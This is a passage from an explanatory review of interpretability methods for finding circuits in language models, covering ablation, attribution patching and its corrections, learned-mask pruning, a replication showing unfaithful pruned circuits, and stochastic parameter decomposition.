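Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the name task, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and making a pronoun agree with its subject. For circuits with the same number of edges, removing the combined circuit harmed the model more than removing the noising circuit did, as expected if the combined circuit includes more of the backups. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges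 on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, combining the experiments lowered the average count by 22 with ACDC, 5 with a gradient method and 90 with learned masks.

These reductions are modest, given that two circuits of 1,000 edges can differ on as many as 2,000. A more stable circuit is also not necessarily more correct. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did, so Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

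The labels seem to reflect real differences in what the edges do. Edges labelled OR mostly carried the same function to the same place, such as several similar heads feeding one later head, while edges labelled AND usually brought together different functions. But the labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, ADDER edges that appear only in the larger one will be mislabelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give the two circuits equal numbers of edges, which is more a convenient assumption than a derived rule.

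The trio in the last row of the table is harder to identify because any two of its components are enough to produce the output, but one isn't. Removing or restoring a single component therefore changes nothing. All three components score zero in both experiments, so combining the experiments doesn't help. The proofs by Chen and colleagues don't cover this case because they treat simple gates connected directly to the output, and a real network may contain other structures.

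### Overdetermined causes

The backup pair is a case of what philosophers have long called *overdetermination*. If two people throw stones at a window and either stone would have broken it, the break doesn't depend on either stone alone. A theory that counts something as a cause only if the effect depends on it therefore implies that neither stone was a cause. When several causes are each sufficient, testing them one at a time for this dependence misses them all. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited this problem, because ablation tests for the same kind of dependence.

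A related case is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had failed. GPT-2's backup heads are closer to this case, since the main heads do most of the copying. Single removal leads to a plainly wrong conclusion about the main heads, which did produce the name. The conclusion about the backup heads is easier to defend, because they did little in the intact run.

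When there is preemption, the result of denoising depends on how the researcher restores a component. Inserting a backup head's recorded output from the normal run restores very little, because the head was mostly idle in that run, so this version would find the main head but not the backup. If the researcher instead sets the backup's mask to 1 and lets it compute its output with the main head missing, it copies the name and gets full credit. Two experiments that are both called denoising can therefore produce different results on whether a backup belongs in the circuit. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about the Hydra effect, and suggest that theories of actual causation, which aim to identify what caused a particular event, may help to answer it.

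Mueller also points out that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example that McGrath and colleagues use for another purpose, y = x + f and f = −x. Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y, but changing x leaves y at 0 because the two effects cancel. A graph with edges from x to f and from f to y therefore suggests that x influences y through f, but removing x would not reveal this.

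### Estimating removals from gradients

Even single removals are costly in a large model, because each one needs its own run. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all of them at once. Let z be a component's normal output, z′ the substitute and L(z) the loss as a function of that output. Near z, the loss is roughly a straight line, so

L(z′) − L(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in z changes. One backward pass, as used in training, computes this gradient for every component. For an edge between two components, the formula uses the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input. Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on a prompt takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas removing the edges one at a time would take a forward pass for each.

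Fully removing a component changes its mask m from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the score is minus the slope at m = 1. For the cancelling pair, this gives −3 for A and +3 for B, which is exact because the score is linear in each mask. The estimate is also exact for the AND pair.

The backup pair has a corner at c = d = 1, so it has no single slope there. Two small variations show what can happen:

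- If the score is 4 × min(1, c + d), either component is still enough, but the score is flat around the intact state. Both slopes are 0, and the gradient misses both components just as single removal does.
- If D is slightly weaker, so that the score is 4 × max(c, 0.9d), the slope for C is 4 and the gradient predicts a drop of 4 when C goes. The real drop is 0.4, because D takes over. The gradient gives D no credit at all.

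In the second variation the estimate is ten times too large, but it identifies the component that was producing the output. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the intact network, so a backup that activates only after a large change does not affect it.

### When the gradient is flat

The gradient can also miss a component that single removal would easily find. The best-known cause is the *softmax*, the formula that attention heads use to turn a score for each earlier token into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose attention scores are s and 0, the first receives a weight of

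w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a component raises s from 0 to 10 and the network's output is 4w. With the component in place, w is 0.99995 and the output is almost exactly 4. Without it, s is 0, the head divides its attention equally and the output is 2, so the true effect of removal is a drop of about 2.

The slope of w at s = 10 is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045. Multiplying this by the change in s, −10, and by 4 gives an estimated drop of 0.0018, about 1,100 times too small. The estimate fails because the gradient describes only tiny changes in s, and a tiny change barely changes w when the head already puts nearly all its attention on one position.

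*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) corrects this by recomputing the softmax with the substituted value and using the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and the slope of the output with respect to the weight is 4. The estimated drop in the output is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is correct.

Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose large positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component with output z adds 4z to the score through one path and subtracts 2z² through another. At z = 1 the slopes are +4 and −4, so the total gradient is 0, but removing the component lowers the score from 2 to 0. AtP\* blocks some of the paths during the backward pass, which breaks the cancellation and reveals that the component affects the score.

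In their comparison, plain attribution patching did much better than the other fast approximations they tried, and the two corrections improved it significantly. To check for missed effects, they propose setting aside the components with high scores and ablating random groups of the others, which gives a statistical limit on how large any missed effects can be.

*Integrated gradients* takes another approach to flat regions, by measuring the slope at several points between the corrupted state and the normal one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply it to edges and call the result EAP-IG. The score for an edge from u to v is

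(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

where x and x′ are the word vectors of the normal and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. They use five. If the attention score in the softmax example rises evenly from 0 to 10 along the way, five steps give an estimated drop of 1.0, half the true value but hundreds of times better than the plain gradient. More steps would bring it closer to 2.

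Averaging also allows KL divergence as the loss. The plain method can't use it because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found with plain gradients, with EAP-IG, and by actually removing one edge at a time, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its normal performance.

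| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| End year of a war | EAP-IG ahead of plain gradients by about 0.1 for small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | Plain gradients gave a wholly unfaithful circuit below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG did not |
| Category of an object | EAP-IG far ahead, and more so for larger circuits |
| Gendered pronoun after a profession | Both behind real removals up to 500 edges, but both above 0.8 |
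| The name task | Both stalled near 0.6 with the logit difference as the loss; real removals soon passed 0.8 |

Plain gradients failed on subject–verb agreement because they gave too low a score to the edge from the input words to the first MLP layer, which the model can't do without. Many of the selected heads then had no route from the input, and nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges once Hanna and colleagues had discarded the disconnected parts. Yet circuits from plain gradients overlap well with circuits that people have found by hand, so a method can find most of the right components and still miss one that all the others depend on.

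EAP-IG moves the whole prompt towards its corrupted version, so every component changes together. It therefore measures something slightly different from single removal, although it is usually described as a better estimate of it. Changing components together can help EAP-IG identify backups. In the variation with a score of 4 × min(1, c + d), if both masks fall together from 1 to 0, the slope for each is 0 during the first half of the fall and 4 during the second. With many steps the average is 2, so C and D each receive half of the total drop of 4, although removing either one alone changes nothing. The faithfulness results can't confirm that this happens in real models, since a circuit can be faithful without its backups.

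*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding the second-order term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature. It screens every attention head with the ordinary estimate, flags doubtful ones with a reliability score, and computes the correction only for those. In the example of 4z − 2z², the corrected estimate is exact because the function has no terms above second order. The correction helps much less with a saturated softmax. Calculated from the intact state, it raises the estimated drop from 0.0018 to 0.011, when the true drop is 2. The correction is small because the curve at s = 10 is so flat that its curvature is tiny too.

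### Gradients in VPD's graphs

VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting weights into subcomponents, also uses gradients, but for a more limited purpose. After other parts of the method select the subcomponents in a circuit, VPD uses gradients to calculate the strength of each edge in the circuit's graph. That strength is the slope of the receiving subcomponent's activation with respect to the sending subcomponent's, multiplied by the sender's activation and by the sender's causal importance (a learned value from 0 to 1). To count only direct effects, the calculation blocks the gradient through every other subcomponent.

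These edges have the same weakness as attribution patching. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the edges are local measures, which can be unrepresentative when a softmax is saturated, and call for a better account of how subcomponents interact. A weak edge in one of their graphs is therefore poor evidence that two subcomponents are unrelated. The risk of missing a relationship is greatest for edges that pass through attention, including those that help explain how a model carries information from one word to another.

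Strong edges are easier to check, because a researcher can remove the sender. In the angle-bracket example, the two strongest positive edges to the prediction ">" came from subcomponents in the last two MLP layers. Removing one lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the two subcomponents behave almost exactly like an ADDER. The separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19, and the joint drop is 3.22. Removing them one at a time therefore gives a fair estimate of each one's effect. The two seem to overlap when measured in probability, where the separate drops add up to 0.69 and the joint drop is only 0.50, because a probability can't fall below zero, which compresses large effects.

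## Learning which components to keep while removing all the rest

Single removals and gradients score one component at a time, so the highest-scoring components may not work together. Searching over whole sets would avoid this, but the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small can form 2^32,491 sets, too many to try. Learned masks make the search a training problem, in which gradient descent adjusts the masks while the network's weights stay fixed.

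### Training a mask

Most versions follow four steps:

1. Give each component a trainable number θ, which determines its mask.
2. Run the network with these masks and compute *task loss + λ × number of components kept*. The task loss is high when the masked network does the task badly or departs from the intact network's output, and λ is the price of keeping a component.
3. Adjust every θ by gradient descent to lower the total, and repeat over many prompts.
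4. Round each mask to 0 or 1. The components with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

The third step is the hard one because a mask that can only be 0 or 1 has zero slope except where it jumps, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move θ. The usual solution is a *relaxation*, which lets masks take values between 0 and 1 during training.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used random masks for this. For each mask they draw a number U evenly from 0 to 1 and compute

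S = σ( (log(U/(1 − U)) + θ) / β )

mask = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly S gathers at the two ends. The second line stretches S slightly past 0 and 1 and cuts off the excess, so the mask can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 1 and θ = 0, it is 0 one time in twelve, 1 one time in twelve and something in between otherwise. At θ = 5 it is exactly 1 about 93 per cent of the time. In place of the number of components kept, the penalty adds up the probabilities that each mask is above 0, σ(θ + β log 11), which change smoothly with θ.

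The search adjusts all the masks together, so it can find components that single removal misses. In the backup pair, where the score is 4 × max(c, d), let the task loss be the drop in the score. The total loss is then 2λ with both components kept, λ with one and 4 with neither. If λ is below 4, the search keeps one component but still drops the other, because keeping both would add λ to the penalty without raising the score.

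### Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning

Cao and colleagues developed *subnetwork probing* to test whether Google's language model BERT had learned grammar, rather than to find circuits. The standard test, training a small network on BERT's activations, had a known weakness because the small network might learn the grammar itself. Subnetwork probing instead set some of BERT's weights to zero, training only the masks that selected those weights and a simple classifier on top. As a control, they repeated the procedure on copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. The table gives the scores out of 100.

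| Task | Trained BERT | Reset, except the word vectors | Fully reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The large gaps for parsing and names suggest that most of that ability came from BERT's training. But masks and a classifier also labelled 71.5 per cent of words correctly using an untrained network, so a high score alone is weak evidence about the network. Cao and colleagues also limited how much the masks could learn by using one mask for each of 72 whole matrices, which left only 72 yes-or-no choices. Accuracy on parts of speech and parsing was still high, so most of the information must have come from BERT or the classifier. The method is still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*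 (2025).

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies learned masks to edges. Where an edge's mask is 0, the receiver gets the sender's output from a corrupted prompt. Each receiver can therefore get a different version of the residual stream, so the method stores all earlier outputs separately, which takes more memory. It sets a target for the share of edges to remove and raises that target during training, rather than fixing λ. Very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so the paper adds a second mask for each sender that can cut all the sender's outgoing edges at once. The last step rounds the masks at a threshold such as 0.5.

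On a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges, where it found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with an instruction and one for prompts with worked examples. Each circuit matched the full model with less than 0.04 per cent of the edges, or about 1,550.

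Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on prompts not used in the search, which earlier work had not done. This guards against circuits that fit only particular prompts. However, both the search and the test used naive masking, replacing everything outside the circuit at once with values from corrupted prompts, so the test cannot detect a circuit that works only under that ablation. In a better check, Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the correct circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones and may lack the large opposing contributions that Oskin measured in language models.

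### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to analyze by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to few others. They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

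Their components, which they call nodes, are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single numbers that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Their masks are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass. To get a gradient, the backward pass replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. A removed node takes its mean value over the training text, and the same mask applies to every prompt and every token position.

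The training minimizes cross-entropy on the task plus a penalty on the number of nodes. A search then finds how many nodes are needed to reach a loss of exactly 0.15. Because the circuits are often badly calibrated, the method then rescales and shifts their logits. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled. They also retuned the settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. These steps give the procedure many chances to find a small circuit with a low loss.

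Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which type it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

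Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the masks. The circuit for closing nested lists counts open brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. If the whole model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found this error in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the intact network is much better evidence of a mechanism than a low loss after ablation, although the researchers simplified this circuit by hand before making the prediction.

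### How cancellation hides components

The cancelling pair, with its score of 2 + 3a − 3b, shows what can go wrong with naive masking. If the task loss is the squared difference from the intact score of 2, the search minimizes

(3a − 3b)² + λ(a + b)

| Kept | Score | Task loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| A only | 5 | 9 | λ |
| B only | −1 | 9 | λ |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |

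The search removes both A and B. Starting from a = b = 1, the slope for each mask is λ, so the masks fall at the same rate and the task loss stays at 0 throughout. Both components then appear unused, although neither can be removed alone. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this weakness geometrically: naive masking requires an unchanged output only at a single point, here a = b = 0. Under mechanistic faithfulness, both components would count as important.

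The search finds a different wrong circuit if the task loss, like cross-entropy, falls as the score for the right answer rises, regardless of the intact network's output. It can then keep A and drop B, because the circuit's score of 5 is higher than the network's 2.

Exact cancellation between two particular components would be a coincidence, but a search over thousands of components can choose a set of removals whose effects happen to cancel. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 components out of 1,000, and about 3.6 × 10^87 ways to choose 30 out of 10,000. Suppose that a randomly chosen set has an even chance of giving the right answer to each prompt, independently of the others. Each added prompt then halves the number of sets that get every answer right, so some set of 5 should answer about 43 prompts correctly by luck, and some set of 30 about 290.

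These figures are only a rough guide, because real components aren't random and real prompts aren't independent. But circuit studies often build their prompts from one template with a few names and two possible answers. Such prompts impose only a few separate requirements, and adding more of the same kind hardly helps.

### Good performance from random networks

A possible reply is that gradient descent might never find these lucky sets. Experiments on untrained networks show that it can.

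Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask that kept or removed each weight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the learned masks raised accuracy from about 10 per cent, the rate of guessing, to 95.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the masked networks reached 65.4 per cent. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones brought the best results to 97.8 per cent on MNIST and 76.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. The same networks with trained weights reached 97.7 and 78.3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is itself a form of training.

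*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. The method learns a score for every weight and keeps the highest-scoring 30 per cent in each layer. It selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random network, and the resulting network classified 73.3 per cent of images correctly. A standard trained network with 21.8 million weights has the same accuracy. The random weights had one fixed size per layer and random signs. When they were drawn from an ordinary bell curve instead, accuracy was about 68 per cent.

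Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. Two of their findings on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Accuracy was highest when they kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also improved accuracy, so having more subnetworks to choose from must have helped.

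The effect extends to transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model whose layers all use the same set of random weights, each with a different mask. With word vectors from a trained model, it reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

These experiments show that good performance under a learned mask doesn't prove that the network could already do the task. They don't show that circuits in trained networks are spurious, because their masks had far more freedom than the ones in circuit studies. The masks were learned over hundreds of thousands or millions of single weights and often kept a large share of them, whereas a circuit search usually keeps a few dozen larger components.

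### A replication that examined the circuits

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), jacob_drori tested whether this happens with the pruning method of Gao and colleagues. The test used small two-layer transformers trained on simple stories and pruned on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified name task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on the first two tasks, and two of the three did on the third.

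The replication then compared the circuits with the models they came from, and found four kinds of mismatch.

Pruning can find a circuit for a task the model doesn't do. In the pronoun task, a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he". In a nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense version with a loss below 0.05, which means an accuracy above 95 per cent. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make the right word likely, not just likelier than the other one. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which jacob_drori calls somewhat reassuring.

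A 30-node circuit for a pronoun task would be weak evidence of a real mechanism, because pruning can produce a circuit that size for the nonsense task, which the model never learned. The 10-node circuit is smaller, but its size alone doesn't show that it is the mechanism the model uses.

One pronoun circuit used a single attention head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit left out all the nodes that compute where to attend, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the head only moved information from nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Anyone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though finding it is a large part of what the head does.

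A node can play a different role in a circuit than in the intact model. One node in a name-task circuit was negative on female names and close to zero on male ones, whereas in the intact model it was positive on male names and close to zero on female ones. Removing a single component could cause this. Suppose the node receives +1 from one component for any name and −1 from another for female names, so that it outputs 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. Removing the first component changes these outputs to 0 and −1. The node still separates the two groups by the same amount, so the change may be fairly harmless.

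Two other examples are harder to excuse. In one circuit, a node lowered the logit of "him" using its activation at the last token, which depended on the gender of the first name. In the intact model, that activation did not depend on the first name at all. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the intact model. Labels based on the pruned activations would therefore describe computations that these nodes don't perform in the intact model.

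Circuits that fit the pruning data equally well can behave differently on new prompts. The simplified name task uses prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could fit it by outputting either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

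jacob_drori pruned one model 100 times with different random starting masks and orders of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mainly use the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they had only the second rule.

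The second rule in these circuits may come from the full model. The model does slightly worse on same-gender prompts, as it would if the second name had some influence, and pruning may have kept this minor pathway because it needed fewer components. Even then, the circuit would misrepresent how the model chooses the pronoun. Results also vary between runs, so a researcher who prunes only once cannot tell which kind of circuit came out.

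### Help from the final rescaling

Pruned circuits also benefit from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its size and partly offsets single removals. Suppose 30 components each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has size 10. After division, the signal is 3/10 = 0.3. If pruning keeps only three of these components and shrinks the stream to size 1, they add 0.3 in total, and the signal after division is still 0.3. The result is the same with a tenth of the contributions, so the other 27 components appear unnecessary.

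The replication confirmed that pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream before the final rescaling. When jacob_drori froze the scale at its value in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing the scale had mixed effects on faithfulness. Circuits generalized better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 numbers in its residual stream, but worse in a smaller model with 1,024.

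The tuned settings may explain this difference. All 100 runs for a given model shared them, so one lucky or unlucky choice could affect every run. The post still recommends freezing the scale because this removes one way to cheat, though others remain.

### How far the criticism reaches

Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their means, while the replication switched to zeros early on because these usually gave much smaller circuits. All four mismatches were therefore found using zero ablation. jacob_drori acknowledges that means might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. Another researcher commented on the post that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments, so the difference in size may depend on the set-up. Repeating the nonsense task and the same-gender test with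 means would show how much of the criticism applies to the original circuits.

Gao and colleagues had already discussed this problem in an appendix. They measure their circuits against causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them should not harm performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any other value it takes on the training text should not harm performance either. Their circuits meet the first requirement on only some tasks. Early results suggested that even the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which tests only one substitute per node.

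They argue that mean ablation is nevertheless adequate for their purpose:

- Unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and even then they should harm performance much more often than they help.
- Means may also remove variation that the model relies on. To reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues removed the circuit from the otherwise intact model and found that performance on the task collapsed.
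- Means over the training text give more complete circuits than values from a matched prompt. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them leaves the name in place, and the search omits the part of the circuit that copies it.

The third argument is sound, but the first is weaker than it looks. It is plausible for a set of nodes chosen at random, but mask training searches for the sets whose removal does the least harm, so it favours the rare cases in which unusual activations help.

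The check in the second argument also can't detect a missing cancelling pair. Suppose the search keeps only the part of the network that contributes 2 to the score. Removing that part lowers the score from 2 to 0, so the circuit passes the check for necessity even though A and B are still wrongly listed as idle.

Replacing components with their means prevents one form of cancellation. If A always adds 3 and B always subtracts 3, replacing either with its mean changes nothing, so neither has an effect that removing both could hide. But suppose A adds 3t and B subtracts 3t, where t varies between prompts and averages 0. Replacing only one with its mean makes the score vary with t, while replacing both leaves the score at 2 on every prompt, so the search would again remove both.

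jacob_drori says explicitly that these results show a flaw only in the pruning algorithm, and they don't count against training models with sparse weights. They do cast some doubt on the size comparison, because a better pruning method might enlarge the circuits of sparse and dense models by different amounts. jacob_drori proposes repeating the comparison with such a method. Researchers can also study sparse models without pruning them for a narrow task. For instance, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights are understandable over the full training distribution.

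A commenter on the post questioned the comparison with random networks, arguing that enough random pieces of metal will include a usable screw, but we can still learn something about a real screw's purpose from its shape. The point is fair, since a trained network contains mechanisms that a search may well find. But the comparison is only meant to show that a low loss isn't enough to tell a mechanism from a lucky selection, and the nonsense task shows that this is true of trained networks too.

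Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of VPD, replied to the post that his group had seen similar things when pruning graphs made from weight subcomponents. He attributed this to cancellation, because with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result by removing important ones whose effects offset each other. His group's first method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), was itself trained by naive masking, keeping the components with the highest gradient scores and removing the others together. He says this problem led the group to remove components at random in later methods, and then to choose the removals adversarially.

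Bushnaq also suspects that recent circuits made of single neurons have the same fault, but he says he has not verified this and names no paper. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of this general kind. Restoring only some of the removed neurons could test Bushnaq's suspicion, which is not itself evidence against the paper's results.

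## Causal importance values and random partial removal

A mask search tests each set of components only with the mask it is currently training, so two components whose effects cancel can both be removed without raising the loss. Bushnaq's group dealt with this by learning how far each component may be removed, then choosing at random how far to remove it in each test. A learned mask uses one number for both. Their approach, *parameter decomposition*, also learns how to divide weight matrices into the components it removes, whereas most circuit studies take heads, neurons or edges as given.

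### From weight matrices to subcomponents

The pieces are subcomponents, each the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. Together they rebuild the matrix W, at least approximately:

W ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method also requires that as few pieces as possible matter on any one example. This requirement can favour using more pieces than are needed to rebuild the matrix. Suppose a matrix compresses five input values into two numbers, and usually only one of the five is nonzero. Two pieces are enough to rebuild the matrix, but most examples would need both. With five pieces, one for each input value, a typical example needs only one.

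### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each component was a full set of network weights, so 100 components took 100 times the network's memory. On each input, APD kept only the k components with the highest gradient scores.

The choice of k caused much of APD's trouble, because nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms a real network uses on an input. One toy network had 100 inputs, with an average of one on at a time. Some components combined two mechanisms when k was 1, and some single mechanisms were spread over several components when k averaged 1.28 over a batch. APD also inherited the errors of gradient estimates, and its penalty on complicated components shrank those components.

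However, the paper's appendix already contained the stricter condition that later versions train for. On each input, the masks of active components stay at 1 while the masks of the others go from 1 to 0, along any path on which no mask ever rises. The output should stay about the same at every point on every such path. Any combination of partial removals of the inactive components lies on one of these paths, so the condition amounts to mechanistic faithfulness.

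The appendix gives two reasons for random partial removal: cancellation, and the possibility that a decomposition unrelated to the network would pass a weaker test. Such a decomposition could consist of unrelated expert networks, each able to do one of the original's tasks, plus a filler component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components then add up to the original weights, and on every input a single expert gives the right output. This decomposition would pass under naive masking but fail under partial removal, which leaves some of the filler and the other experts switched on.

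APD did not train on the condition because there are too many paths to check. Its developers only tested random combinations of removals after training, on two toy networks. One of the developers, Stefan Heimersheim, then suggested training on an early version of this test.

### Predicting causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) made that change. Its method, SPD, replaces APD's large components with subcomponents of single matrices, and the top-k choice with a *causal importance* value g for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means that any amount of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the output, and 1 means that all of it must stay. At 0.95, up to 5 per cent can be removed.

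Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. Each network takes one number as input, v·x, where x is the vector entering the weight matrix. It passes this number through a hidden layer, which has 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

A predictor this simple can't account for what happens elsewhere in the network. A subcomponent may respond strongly to an input even though a later layer doesn't use its output. VPD therefore uses a single transformer that receives the activations entering all the weight matrices and predicts all the importance values together. For a language model with 67 million parameters, this transformer has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters.

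The predictor is much larger than the network it helps to explain, which raises the concern that it might perform some of the network's computation itself. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD should in theory work with any way of predicting g, however complicated. Whether that is true depends on how SPD uses the predicted values.

### Two ways to turn importance into masks

*Causal importance masking* uses the values themselves as the masks, m = g. It is a form of naive masking, because it removes everything it can in one fixed way. *Stochastic masking* treats each value as a lower limit:

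m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, separately for each subcomponent.

| Causal importance | Mask under causal importance masking | Mask under stochastic masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Anywhere from 0.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

SPD trains with stochastic masks. It minimizes

weight error + β₁ × output error + β₂ × single-matrix output error + β₃ × Σ gᵖ

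The weight error is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. (The SPD paper calls this term "faithfulness", but it concerns the weights, not the behaviour of a circuit.) The two output errors, or *reconstruction losses*, measure how far the masked network's output is from the original's, using KL divergence for language models and squared differences for the toy networks. The last term, the *importance-minimality loss*, adds up the importance values after raising each to a power p. Without it, setting every g to 1 would be a perfect solution.

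One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, recording its outputs and the vector x that enters each weight matrix.
2. Compute v·x for every subcomponent and use its predictor to get g.
3. Draw a new r for every subcomponent on every input, and compute the masks.
4. Rebuild all the matrices from their masked subcomponents, run the network again and measure the output error.
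5. Do the same with one matrix masked at a time and the others intact.
6. Add up the losses, and adjust the vectors u and v and the predictors by gradient descent to lower the total.

Suppose a subcomponent has g = 0.2 and the random draw is r = 0.5. Its mask is then 0.6, and raising g by 0.1 would raise the mask by 0.05. If a higher mask would bring the output closer to the original, the gradient of the output error pushes g up, while the importance-minimality loss always pushes it down. Over many steps, g should stay high only where removal does damage. A subcomponent with g = 0 still has an average mask of 0.5, so training can correct g if it is wrong. In APD, training could not correct the wrong exclusion of a component outside the top k in this way.

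One random draw per step was enough. The fifth step takes more compute because it needs a separate run for each matrix. VPD combines the fourth and fifth steps by masking a randomly chosen number of matrices in a single run.

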